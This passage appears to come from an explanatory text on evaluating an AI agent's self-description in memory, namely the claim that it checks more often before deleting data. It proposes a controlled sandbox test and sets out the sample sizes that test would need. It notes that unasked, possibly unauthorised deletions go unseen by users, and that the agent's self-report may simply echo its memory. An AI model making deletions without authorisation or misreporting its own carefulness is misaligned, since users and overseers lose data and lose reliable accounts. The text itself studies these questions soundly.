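The total rises by 18 points, although the agent checked each kind of file exactly as often as before. It rises because users asked the agent to delete more of their own data in June, and the agent had always checked those deletions more often.

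A controlled test would restore the agent's state from May and give both versions the same deletion tasks in a sandbox. Some tasks should involve an unauthorised deletion and others a harmless one, because asking about every temporary file would annoy users without making the agent usefully more careful. Distinguishing a checking rate of 90% from one of 80% would take about 200 runs of each version.

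A third version should have June's memory with a neutral sentence in place of the claim. If its checking rate falls back to May's level, the claim itself is producing the caution. The claim would then be accurate, but the agent would be careful because it reads that it is, and it could stop being careful if a later revision dropped the claim.

Asking the agent whether it has become more careful adds little evidence, since it may be reading the same entry. Users can't tell either, because they see the confirmations the agent asks for but may never learn about a deletion it made without asking.

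The invented counts alone do not settle whether the narrative's sentence is accurate. The rates for user data are identical in both months, but with samples this small, the true rate could have risen or fallen by about ten percentage points. Until someone runs the controlled test, the software could replace the sentence with one generated from the log: "Checked before 45 of 50 deletions of user data in May and 72 of 80 in June."
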